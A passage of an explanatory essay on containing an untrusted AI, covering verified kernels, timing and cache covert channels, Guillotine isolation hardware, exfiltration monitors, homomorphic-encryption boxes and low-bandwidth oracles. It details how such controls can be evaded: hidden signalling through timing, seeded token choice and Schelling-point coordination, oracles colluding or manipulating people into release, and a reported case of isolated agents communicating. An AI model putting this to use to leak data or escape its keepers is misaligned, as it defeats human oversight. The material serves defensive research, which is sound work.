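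The developers first had to replace the kernel's original scheduler, which leaked information through its decisions about which program to run next, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the project's own history. The new scheduler follows a fixed rota in which every partition gets turns of a set length. The developers also had to forbid some features between partitions, including a type of message that makes the sender wait until the receiver accepts it, because the sender can learn from the wait what the receiver is doing.

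The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and the kernel's assembly code are correct. It covers a machine with one processor, on which no device can read or write memory directly. That last assumption is a problem for AI, because GPUs normally depend on direct access to memory. The seL4 Foundation reports that the company Proofcraft has since completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, but the proof still doesn't cover GPUs.

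The proof did not cover timing because the seL4 verification "has no concept of time", as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains. The model records what the kernel does and in what order, but not how long it takes. Murray and colleagues describe one channel that this leaves open. A program can make a request to the kernel just before its turn ends. The kernel has to finish the request before it switches partitions, so the next partition starts late, with a delay that depends on the request. The kernel could close this channel by refusing requests near the end of a turn, but this requires knowing the kernel's worst-case execution time.

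### Protecting time

Caches are a harder problem. A program can fill a cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and measure how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used. A confined program could therefore send a message by choosing which parts of its own memory to read, without writing anything. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully exclude such channels on ordinary hardware and that the best option was to reduce their capacity.

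Ge and Chothia (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that operating systems should protect time as they already protect memory. In their design, the kernel gives each partition its own share of the large caches. It can't divide the small caches and other records inside a processor core, so it resets them every time it switches partitions. The length of a reset may depend on what the last program did, so the kernel always waits as long as the longest possible reset would take before it starts the next partition. If resets take between 2 and 10 microseconds, for example, every switch takes 10.

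This worked well in tests, but mainstream x86 and Arm processors turned out to keep some records that no instruction can reset. Other researchers then gave an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction that resets such records. Buckley and colleagues report that the instruction closed every known channel of this kind on that processor and made the core only 0.4 percent larger.

Proving that time protection works is difficult because chip makers deliberately leave many details unspecified, including the exact order in which a processor reads memory. Buckley and colleagues calculate a set of all the addresses that a partition might touch, without trying to predict the order. They then prove that no sequence of reads and writes to those addresses can affect another partition's timing. The set can be much larger than necessary, as long as it stays within the partition's own share of memory.

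Their theorem applies to any system that keeps track of these addresses, provided the hardware meets a stated contract. It covers a single processor core and partitions that never communicate with each other. It does not cover physical signals such as heat and power draw, or competition for the connection to memory.

Joining this theorem to the existing seL4 proofs, which run to more than a million lines, broke many of them. A new approach removed the main cause of the breakages, but the verification was still in progress, according to the abstract of a September talk by Rob Sison (seL4 Summit, 2026). *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) also evaluates ways for one partition to send messages to another without opening a timing channel in the opposite direction. A confined AI would need these mechanisms because its keepers have to send it questions and receive answers. Researchers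 still have to formalize and verify them.

The hardware contract is the other unfinished part. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the seL4 timing proof relies entirely on this contract. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's design meets a related type of contract, which lists the only events that may affect timing. A chip maker would have to apply such a method to a real product before anyone could rely on the full result. Until then, it is safer to give a confined AI its own machine and control when its answers are released.

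### Calculating a channel's capacity

When designers can't close a channel, they can calculate how much it carries. If a receiver can tell N signals apart and the sender can send r of them per second, the capacity is at most

C = r × log₂ N bits per second.

Suppose an AI answers one question every ten seconds and can delay each answer by up to a second. If an observer can distinguish eight different delays, the timing of each answer carries three extra bits. That is 0.3 bits per second, or about 26,000 bits a day, enough for roughly 500 words of plain text. A supervisor could hold every answer until the next multiple of ten seconds. If the AI is always ready by then, the number of distinguishable delays falls to 1, and the timing carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

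Noise lowers the capacity, but usually not to zero. Suppose each signal is a single bit that arrives wrong with probability e. The capacity per signal is then

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If 11 percent of the bits arrive wrong, each signal still carries half a bit of information. The capacity reaches zero only when half the bits arrive wrong, because the receiver then learns nothing about what was sent. This is why Lampson expected standard coding methods to get information through faint or noisy channels.

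The calculation changes if some signals take longer than others. Suppose a short signal takes one second and a long one takes two. If the sender uses them equally often, it sends one bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or 0.67 bits per second. It can send slightly more by using short signals more often. The number of different messages that fit into t seconds is the number that fit into t − 1 seconds plus the number that fit into t − 2. This number grows by a factor of about 1.618 each second, so the maximum rate is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. A designer needs this higher figure because no sender can exceed it.

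### Separate processors for the AI

Many timing channels exist because programs share a processor. In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose that a dangerous AI not share a processor with its supervisor. The supervisor is a hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines. Hypervisors normally use the same processor cores as the machines they supervise.

In Guillotine, the AI's code runs on model cores and the hypervisor runs on hypervisor cores. Each group has its own caches, memory and wiring, and no wire leads from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. But the hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, clear its caches or cut its power.

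The AI can use a disk, a network or a GPU only through a port, which the hypervisor grants for one particular device. The AI's software writes a request in a shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor checks the request, operates the device and puts the result in the shared area. It can log everything that passes through the port, and it limits how often the AI can signal so that the AI can't overload it with requests.

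Lampson was concerned with what a program could send out, but Mickens and colleagues also worry about what the AI could learn. An AI that worked out the hypervisor's internal state from shared caches might find a way to take control of the hypervisor. Separate caches prevent the AI from learning this through the caches, but it could still measure how long the hypervisor takes to answer each request, so a careful design would also pad those times.

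Guillotine also locks the model cores' memory so that the AI can't add new machine code, which Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-improvement. The lock would help less if the AI's software included an interpreter, because an interpreter reads new programs as ordinary data.

If a detector or the people in charge suspect the AI of misbehaving, they can move it to a stricter level of isolation:

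| Level | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its ports under the normal rules |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its ports or logs more of what it does |
| Severed | It loses all its ports but keeps running, so that people can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The cables are damaged and need replacing |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

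Seven administrators control these levels. Three of them can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five, so an AI that persuaded four of them still couldn't get its limits relaxed. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the machine goes offline.

Each Guillotine hypervisor also refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to prevent AIs from improving each other. This precaution is sensible because METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other.

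Guillotine, proposed by Mickens and colleagues, would require new chips. Its trusted base includes the chips, the hypervisor and a misbehavior detector that they treat as a black box. They recommend formally verifying the hypervisor, which they consider worth the considerable labor. The hypervisor can be simpler than a traditional one because it doesn't run on the same processors as the AI.

### A gateway that rewrites traffic

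Answers still have to leave the machine over a cable. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway, the Secure Gateway Device, to remove hidden signals from network traffic. They intended it for treaty inspections, where the suspect is the operator of a data center. It would also suit a machine whose software a confined AI may have taken over.

Network traffic travels in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other technical details. Some header fields, such as the number from which a connection starts counting its data, can hold almost any value, so anyone who chose the values could use them to send a message. The device therefore overwrites these fields and keeps a table of the changes so that the connection still works. The new values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. So that neither the operator nor the inspector can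 choose the new values, each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It records a commitment to their contents, called a hash, and sends only the hash to the inspector for later spot checks. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it.

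Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much information could still get through. In 10 milliseconds, a link that carries 100 billion bits per second can send up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes each. An operator who can choose how many to send in each 10-millisecond window can convey log₂ 625,000, or about 19 bits, per window, which is about 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. If the device fixes both the number and the order, the remaining timing signals come from opening and closing connections.

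Faked breakdowns are harder to prevent because real hardware also breaks down. At the failure rates Meta published, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs should have about 96 unexpected failures a day. If the operator chooses where each failure cuts off a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, each failure carries about 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day. An inspector could look for suspicious failure rates, or the device could add fake failures to hide any pattern.

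Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block every bit is probably futile. Their design assumes that no radio signal, power line or heat source can carry information around the cable. They have simulated part of the device in software but have not yet tested it in practice.

### The model's own text

An AI that answers questions has to send text, which makes its replies one of Lampson's legitimate channels. No gateway can fix the words in advance, so someone who took over the server could use steganography to hide data in ordinary-looking replies. Rinberg and colleagues worked out how to limit the use of this technique to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

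A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one at random. The defense makes this choice repeatable. Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.2. One standard method assigns "red" the range from 0 to 0.5, "blue" the range from 0.5 to 0.8, and "green" the range from 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces 0.62, an honest server has to choose "blue". A trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and flag any other word.

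Rounding makes the check less exact. If the seed produces 0.500001, a tiny difference in how two chips add numbers could move the boundary between "blue" and "red" and change the word chosen, so the checker has to accept both. If the checker accepts A tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ A hidden bits. Adding these limits across all positions gives a limit for the whole reply, whatever code the attacker uses.

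In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left about 2 percent of tokens in doubt. If each of those had two acceptable values and every other token had one, a model could hide at most 20 bits in a reply of 1,000 tokens. Without any check, a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens could send about 17 bits per token, or 17,000 bits in a reply of that length.

The tested checker is looser than this. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, its limit is less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token. With that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Checking a reply takes less computation than writing it, because the trusted computer can process the finished reply in a single pass.

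It is unclear how often the checker flags honest tokens. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or one in 100, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. The lower figure is probably the intended one, since Cankaya and colleagues use it and the paper's graphs also show the rate in percent. If errors were independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies would contain a flagged token at the lower rate, and more than 99 percent would at the higher rate.

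The limit works against the theft of a large model because of the model's size, but it does little to protect a short secret. At 0.1 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 2,600 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words. The server in the example, which could still leak five gigabytes a day, could send the key in less than a thousandth of a second. Rinberg and colleagues note that a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key.

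The limit also depends on several assumptions. The trusted computer must in fact be trustworthy, the records of what the server sent must be complete, and the attacker must have no other channel, such as timing. The attacker also must not control the seed, because a server that could try many seeds and keep the most useful one could send hidden messages that pass the check.

### Watching for a slow leak

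An operator who checks millions of tokens needs a rule for combining small pieces of evidence. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) provides a rule under which the chance that an honest server ever sets off the alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every reply. Suppose 10 percent of honest replies contain a mismatch above a certain size. The monitor might multiply the score by 5.5 when it finds such a mismatch and by 0.5 when it doesn't. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

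0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. If the server is leaking data and such mismatches become more common, the score tends to rise. Four in a row would take it from 1 to 915.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, a score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever getting that high, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. The other half a percent in the guarantee covers the chance that the monitor underestimated how often honest replies contain mismatches. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch.

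Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 resampled streams of 250 replies for each setting. No honest stream set off the alarm. The monitor always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies. It did much worse against an attacker who knew the seed and could stay closer to honest behavior. On two of the four models, it caught that attacker in fewer than 2 percent of streams at every rate they tested. One attacker it never caught sent 0.03 bits per token, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 30 replies.

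For comparison, they set up the 2025 checker to raise an alarm at the first token it rated as dangerous, and it raised false alarms on almost all the honest streams. This confirms that a low error rate per token isn't enough for long-term monitoring. It isn't quite a fair test of Rinberg and colleagues' work, though, because Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine the evidence.

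The guarantee assumes that the monitored replies come from the same model, hardware, software and mix of questions as the honest replies the operator used for calibration. It also requires a period when the operator knows the server is honest. Keepers of a confined AI can hold the equipment constant, but they will probably want to ask new kinds of questions and would then have to recalibrate the monitor.

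Keepers could also try to remove the rounding differences. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and mapped the replies as a branching tree. The replies split at about 5 percent of the points in the tree, compared with only 0.2 percent for a Llama model run on the researchers' own equipment. Cankaya and colleagues say that exact repetition is already possible if the hardware, the software and the grouping of the work stay the same. Keepers who recompute every answer could then reject any that doesn't match exactly, which would leave a compromised server no freedom to choose words.

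### A signal in the intended answer

Replay checks protect against a compromised server that changes the model's output. If the model itself signals through its intended output, a rerun would reproduce the signal exactly, as it would a deceptive answer, so the check offers no protection. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude signalling by the model.

The keepers can still limit how many different answers the model can give. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, a free-form answer of 100 tokens can carry up to about 1,700 bits. The model can send at most four bits per question if it has to choose one of 16 permitted answers and the supervisor always releases the answer at a fixed time.

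## Running the AI under encryption

Designers can pad timing, separate processors and rewrite packets, but these measures close only known channels. Encryption could also close unknown ones. If an AI computes entirely on encrypted data, the machine running it handles only numbers that look random, so an observer can't learn what the AI is doing from the machine's heat, timing or memory use.

### Adding two encrypted numbers

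A computer normally has to decrypt data before using them. With homomorphic encryption, it can calculate on the encrypted data. The result is also encrypted, so only someone with the secret key can read it.

In a toy version, the secret key is the number 123, and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. To encrypt a digit m, choose a random number a and a small random error e, and calculate

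b = 123 × a + 100 × m + e.

The encrypted digit is the pair (a, b). A computer that doesn't know the key can add two encrypted digits by adding the pairs:

| | a | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted 3 | 457 | 4 | 515 |
| Encrypted 5 | 802 | −3 | 143 |
| Sum | 259 | | 658 |

To read the sum, the key holder subtracts 123 × 259 from 658 and adds thousands until the result is between 0 and 999. That gives 801, which rounds to 800, so the digit is 8.

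The leftover 1 is the sum of the two errors. After enough additions, the errors could add up to more than 50, and the rounding would then give the wrong digit. Multiplication also works on encrypted numbers, but it makes the errors grow much faster. Practical schemes therefore use bootstrapping, which shrinks the error by running the decryption procedure itself under encryption. Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation, because on bits x × y means "x and y" and 1 − x means "not x".

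Anyone could find the toy key by trying all 1,000 possibilities. Real schemes replace both a and the key with lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Recovering the key from many such encryptions is a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Nobody knows a practical way to solve it, though school algebra would be enough if there were no errors.

### Christiano's box

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using this to hold an AI that nobody trusts. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagined a self-improving AI called Hal, which people want to ask for the design of a second AI that is provably friendly. The scheme works like this:

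1. The keepers encrypt Hal's program and all the data it needs, and keep the secret key away from the machine.
2. They run Hal under encryption for some time and then destroy it.
3. Still under encryption, they run a test on whatever Hal wrote as its output. The result is a single encrypted bit.
4. They decrypt that bit. If the output failed, they decrypt nothing else.
5. If it passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what it outputs.

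The box also works for other questions, if the keepers can test the answers automatically. As an extra precaution, they could multiply each bit of the answer by the test result while both are still encrypted. An answer that failed the test would then become all zeros before it reached the key holder.

Christiano argues by contradiction that nothing else gets out. If an observer with antennas and thermometers could tell whether the machine was running Hal or a harmless program of the same length, that observer could break the encryption by running an encrypted copy of one of the two programs and watching the machine. So if nobody can break the encryption, no such observer exists.

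This is a slightly weaker guarantee than noninterference, because the two runs only have to look the same to anyone with a feasible amount of computing power. But it doesn't depend on a model of the processor, whereas the proofs about seL4 depend on what their model includes. It also covers attacks on the operating system. Hal can't issue a command, because the machine does the same sequence of arithmetic whatever Hal computes.

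| Channel | Effect of the encryption |
|---|---|
| Heat, power draw, radio signals and caches of the machine that runs the AI | Closed, if the encryption holds and the key is elsewhere |
| Commands to the operating system or network | Closed |
| Length of the run | Closed only if the keepers fix the number of steps in advance |
| Result of the test | One bit per run |
| Released answer | Open |
| Computer and people that decrypt the answer | Open |

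Fixing the number of steps wastes time if Hal finishes early, because nobody can see that it has finished. Keepers might decrypt a "finished" bit once a minute to reduce this waste, but Hal could then send information by choosing when to finish. If they checked for up to 1,024 minutes, Hal would have 1,024 finishing times to choose from and could send ten bits.

The amount of information Hal can send through the released answer depends on how many answers would pass the test. If the question has only one correct answer, such as the prime factors of a number in increasing order, Hal can choose only whether to give it. But an enormous number of designs for an entire AI would probably pass, so Christiano's original use of the box, to produce such a design, is one of the riskiest.

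### Whether a good enough test exists

Christiano called the friendliness test the weak point of his scheme. One commenter thought people were very unlikely to learn how to prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly before they could build a friendly AI directly. The proof methods the commenter had in mind start with a fairly simple program written by trusted people and show that each self-modification preserves its goals. Checking a finished program from an enemy would take much stronger methods.

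Christiano replied that Hal could write the proof and the keepers would only have to check it. People would still need a formal language to define "friendly", and he accepted that this might be as hard as the original problem. The commenter's objection seems right about friendly AIs, but it barely applies to narrower questions. If Hal's task is to prove a mathematical theorem, a proof checker can check the answer.

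The test also has to work without human judgment, because no person can look at the answer before it leaves the box. Nobody can monitor Hal's reasoning during the run either. Keepers who want to watch an AI as well as limit it would have to decrypt more, and everything they decrypt gives the AI another channel for sending information out of the box.

### Who holds the key

The machine that runs Hal doesn't need the secret key, but some other machine has to use it. Christiano worried that computations with the key would give off radiation from which a sufficiently powerful AI could recover the key. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed a similar leak from a military cipher machine, which caused spikes on an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory. The spikes revealed the secret message even though the machine used a one-time pad, a method of encryption that is mathematically unbreakable.

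Christiano suggested using a quantum computer for the computations that involve the key, which he thought could probably guarantee that nothing leaked. He thought a formal proof would require the keepers to destroy the key and reveal the final message by some new cryptographic method.

Whoever holds the key can also read everything Hal wrote, including answers that failed the test. The keepers can split the key so that, for example, any five of seven people can decrypt an answer together but four can't. Critics of cryptographic boxes also worry about the key holders' power, since they would decide whether anyone could use a superintelligence. Splitting the key among several countries would reduce that problem, though the holders could still collude.

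Obfuscation might eventually replace the key holder. It turns a program into an "encrypted" version that anyone can run but nobody can understand (*Obfuscation*, 2026). Such a program could contain both the key and the test, and would decrypt an answer only if the answer passed. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) describes diamond iO, a method that allows only the result of a correctly run computation to be decrypted. Better-established methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Diamond iO is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less-tested assumptions.

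Even a practical obfuscated program couldn't prevent people from copying it, so it couldn't keep a reliable count of the answers it had released. Somebody could make a thousand copies and ask each one a different question.

### What the encryption costs

The main practical objection is that running an AI under encryption takes much more computation. Critics estimate that it takes from 100 to 1,000,000 times as much. One basis for this range is a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. It took 1.8 seconds per image under encryption, while a laptop took 0.91 milliseconds per image without encryption on the same set of images. The encrypted run took 1,978 times as long, but the two runs used different machines and possibly different networks.

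Applied to the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 10,000 tokens in 14 seconds, these figures would mean:

| Overhead | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 minutes |
| 1,978 | 7.7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 162 days |

These estimates are extrapolations, and a large language model might not behave like a small image classifier. The critics also cite a figure of about 9 seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers, which takes about a nanosecond without encryption. That is a slowdown of billions of times, far above their own upper estimate. This figure probably overstates the slowdown for a neural network, because some schemes pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted message and multiply them all at once.

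The paper's formula also overestimates the total computation, since it doubles the amount with every sequential step. At that rate no deep network could run under encryption, but bootstrapping prevents this growth by keeping the computation for each step roughly constant.

The critics' argument is stronger for training. They assume that the keepers would encrypt the AI's whole development, because an AI could be dangerous before its training was finished. With an overhead of 1,000, a training run that costs $100 million would cost $100 billion. In an optimistic scenario, special chips might reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100, but they cannot change the fact that encrypted data take up far more space than ordinary data. Even with an overhead of 10, a company would have to spend ten times as much as its competitors to get the same model, which it is unlikely to do voluntarily.

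Running an already trained model under encryption is more affordable. If the price of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then with a 1,000-fold overhead an encrypted answer would cost about as much as an ordinary answer of the same quality did 2.7 years earlier. Keepers might well pay that for a few important questions. However, the model would have been trained outside the box.

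One reply to the critics proposes replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold a meaningless share of the data. For example, two machines could store the digit 3 as 8 and 5, because their sum, 13, ends in 3. Each share alone is a random digit. This method is reportedly faster by several orders of magnitude, and its security doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. However, the shares must be kept apart, and an observer who could measure the power draw of every machine might be able to combine them.

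Other methods hide data with less computation but give up some of the protection. zkSecurity, a security firm, mentions a system called MOSAIC that uses masked multiplication to run models of about 70 billion parameters on somebody else's computer. The owner of a private number x can have another computer multiply it by 7 by adding a random mask r, sending x + r, receiving 7x + 7r and subtracting 7r. This protects a customer's data from the other computer. But in some steps of a language model, a mask of this kind doesn't cancel out. If the owner's machine does those steps without encryption, it processes part of the AI's computation in readable form, which reopens that machine's side channels.

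### The lattice results of 2026

All of this depends on the encryption, and AI has become good at breaking encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. In Olejnik and Naskrecki's *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), AI agents found attacks on eight published designs. In each case the underlying mathematical problem remained hard, but the design built on it had a flaw. One scheme leaked information about its decryption errors through a bit that showed whether it had accepted a message. Christiano's box also reveals a pass-or-fail bit, so its designers would have to avoid the same mistake.

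In November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on one of the underlying problems. Solving LWE, a lattice problem, amounts to finding a nearby point in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. In the unstructured version, each list of random numbers is independent of the others. Structured versions save space by generating many lists from one. A common method moves each number one place to the right and brings the last one to the front with its sign reversed, so that (3, 1, 4, 1) becomes (−1, 3, 1, 4). A table of 1,024 lists, each 1,024 numbers long, then takes 1,024 random numbers to specify instead of about a million.

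The length of the list is called the degree, n. The version with a single block of this kind is Ring-LWE. Module-LWE combines several blocks, and their number is the rank, k. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the new quantum algorithm solves some versions of both problems in a time of about

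n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. To see how slowly this grows, ignore the rank and all constants. Doubling the degree from 1,024 to 2,048 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, while 2ⁿ goes from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

The constants are so large that the attack is useless at present. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of two US encryption and signature standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need less computation but are still impractical. CIRG expects improvements soon and can't yet say whether they will threaten the standards.

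Homomorphic encryption is more exposed to this line of attack than the standards are. BGV, BFV and CKKS, three widely used families of schemes, rely on Ring-LWE, usually with the same sign-reversing structure that the attack exploits. A fourth, TFHE, encrypts data with unstructured LWE but normally uses a structured problem for bootstrapping. CIRG points out that the attack's advantage grows with the degree, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep at 256, gaining security by raising the rank instead. Schemes based on Ring-LWE have the lowest possible rank and often use degrees between 8,192 and 65,536.

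That doesn't mean anyone can break them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the size of the errors and the range of the numbers also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and that the attack applies to extremely large degrees. CIRG's estimate of the resources needed for an attack covers the two standards but not homomorphic encryption, which needs its own estimate. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, which protects Module-LWE more than Ring-LWE.

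Designers could switch to unstructured lattices. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) stresses that the attack doesn't weaken them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but CIRG agrees with her and adds that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) expects cryptographers to fall back on them despite their larger keys.

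The switch would greatly increase the computation needed to run an encrypted AI, because the structure allows multiplication in about n × log₂ n steps instead of n². At a degree of 32,768, that is roughly 2,000 times fewer steps. The actual increase depends on the scheme, but it would come on top of an overhead that is already hard to manage.

Researchers have also studied attacks on unstructured LWE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes about 2 to the power of a constant times n/ln ln n steps for certain ranges of numbers and errors. This is only slightly faster than exponential time, because ln ln n is still less than 3 when n is a million.

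*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack on Ring-LWE when the keys are made of zeros and ones, as they are in some homomorphic schemes. The attack needs no quantum computer, but it relies on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain search problems are. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an ordinary exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer's memory.

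A break in the encryption wouldn't automatically let Hal out. Hal never sees the encrypted form of its own computation, and an AI on an ordinary computer couldn't run a quantum attack. The likelier danger is that someone outside, perhaps with the help of another AI, later decrypts a saved copy of the run and reads everything Hal wrote, including the answers that failed the test. Keepers should therefore delete the encrypted records as soon as they have decrypted the answer.

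## Whether a short answer can still do harm

Keepers who limit a confined AI to a few bits per question prevent it from sending out a stolen database or the plans for a weapon. But they can't reduce the limit to zero. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose question about leakproofing the singularity Yampolskiy took up, pointed out that a system from which nothing leaks is useless, because people can't even observe it. An AI that is worth running therefore has some effect on the outside world. The usual argument for keeping its answers short is that the effect will then be small:

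1. The only open channel carries at most n bits.
2. The harm an answer can do grows with the number of bits it carries.
3. Therefore, if n is small, the harm is small.

*The AGI Containment Problem* gives an argument, which it credits to Yampolskiy, that an AI answering only a few multiple-choice questions has "no room to hide messages or tricks". Designers can establish that an answer carries at most n bits by counting the signals a receiver can tell apart. It is much less clear that harm grows with the number of bits, because a single "yes" can matter more than a long report.

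### A list of permitted answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts with a deliberately pessimistic case. An arbitrarily intelligent AI can affect the world only through its answers, and escaping would earn it more reward than anything else. At least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. If the AI can give any answer, it will find that one and give it.

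Their low-bandwidth oracle can't give the dangerous answer because it has to choose from a list that people have checked beforehand. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". After the AI answers, people act on the answer, see how well it worked and reward the AI accordingly. For example, they could list 16 companies and ask which one's stock will perform best over the next week. If the chosen company comes in r-th place, the reward is

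(16 − r) / (16 − 1).

The best company earns the AI a reward of 1, the third best about 0.87 and the worst 0.

A short answer can save people a lot of work: ten bits are enough to identify the most promising of 1,024 research projects. Nobody can tell from one project's results whether it was the best choice, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random. The AI's reward then depends on how much better its chosen project does than the random one.

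The AI should send only the number of its answer, and the supervisor should display the text that people wrote for that number. If the AI sent text instead, it could use that text to attack the computer that displays it. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a flaw in xterm, a program that displays text on many Unix computers. Special characters in the text could set the window's title to a command and then make xterm type the title as if the user had entered it.

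Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a looser rule, under which people estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter. This would let the AI express more, but it works only if people can make that estimate for an AI far more intelligent than they are. With a written list of answers, they can at least consider each one.

People who question a confined AI also need to consider what will happen after they read the answer. Suppose they ask which of 16 banks will fail first, and publish the reply. The reply carries only four bits, and a bank's name is harmless as text, but depositors may rush to withdraw their money from the bank it names. The AI could therefore make almost any answer come true and collect its reward.

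Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend what they call "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer stays the same whether or not the AI answers. For instance, announcing the AI's choice of stock may raise that stock's price, but the best answer doesn't change if the same stock would have come first anyway. The worst questions are those where the AI can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. Their counterfactual oracle design avoids this problem by rewarding only answers that nobody reads.

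### Combining two safe answers

Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle then chooses from 32 messages that people have checked.

Together, however, the two oracles can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations of messages, which nobody has checked. If one combination would lead people to release both AIs, each oracle can supply its half. The oracles don't need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do. Checking all 1,024 combinations might be practical, but with five oracles there would be more than 33 million.

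Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to run the oracles one at a time. People run the first oracle, check its answer, reward it and shut it down before running the second. This works only if people can split the question into parts and check the answer to each part separately.

Suppose a power company has a fault in a network of 32 districts, each with 32 substations. The first oracle names a district, and engineers confirm from their meters that the fault is there. The second oracle then names a substation, which the engineers can also inspect. Together the two answers carry ten bits, but only one district and one substation can pass the checks, so the oracles have almost no freedom to send a message of their own.

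A ten-bit password is different, because a lock doesn't reveal whether the first five bits are right. People would have to read both halves before checking either, so the oracles could use all ten bits to deliver a dangerous message instead of the password.

The same problem can arise with a single AI that answers several questions. If it optimizes for its total reward, it can give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial that the AI optimize only for the reward for its current answer.

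### One bit about the right fact

Schroeder de Witt argues that even a single bit can be too much. He uses Lampson's example of a customer whose data a program can leak through its bill. Suppose she limits the leak to one bit per bill, so the program's owner learns only whether the amount is odd or even. If her medical file is one megabyte, a single bill can reveal at most one eight-millionth of it.

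This limit is less reassuring if the program can choose which bit of the file to leak. Schroeder de Witt considers strategic programs, which can reason about what would be useful to send and how the other side would interpret it. If the program and its owner both realize that the most damaging fact in the file is whether the customer has a particular disease, the program can use an odd amount for "yes" and an even amount for "no".

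The program and the receiver can agree on which fact to send without using the channel. In game theory, a Schelling point is a choice that people or programs can converge on without discussing it. If the file contained 1,000 yes-or-no facts and none stood out, the program would need about ten bits to identify a fact and one more to give its value. With a Schelling point, it would need only the one bit for the value.

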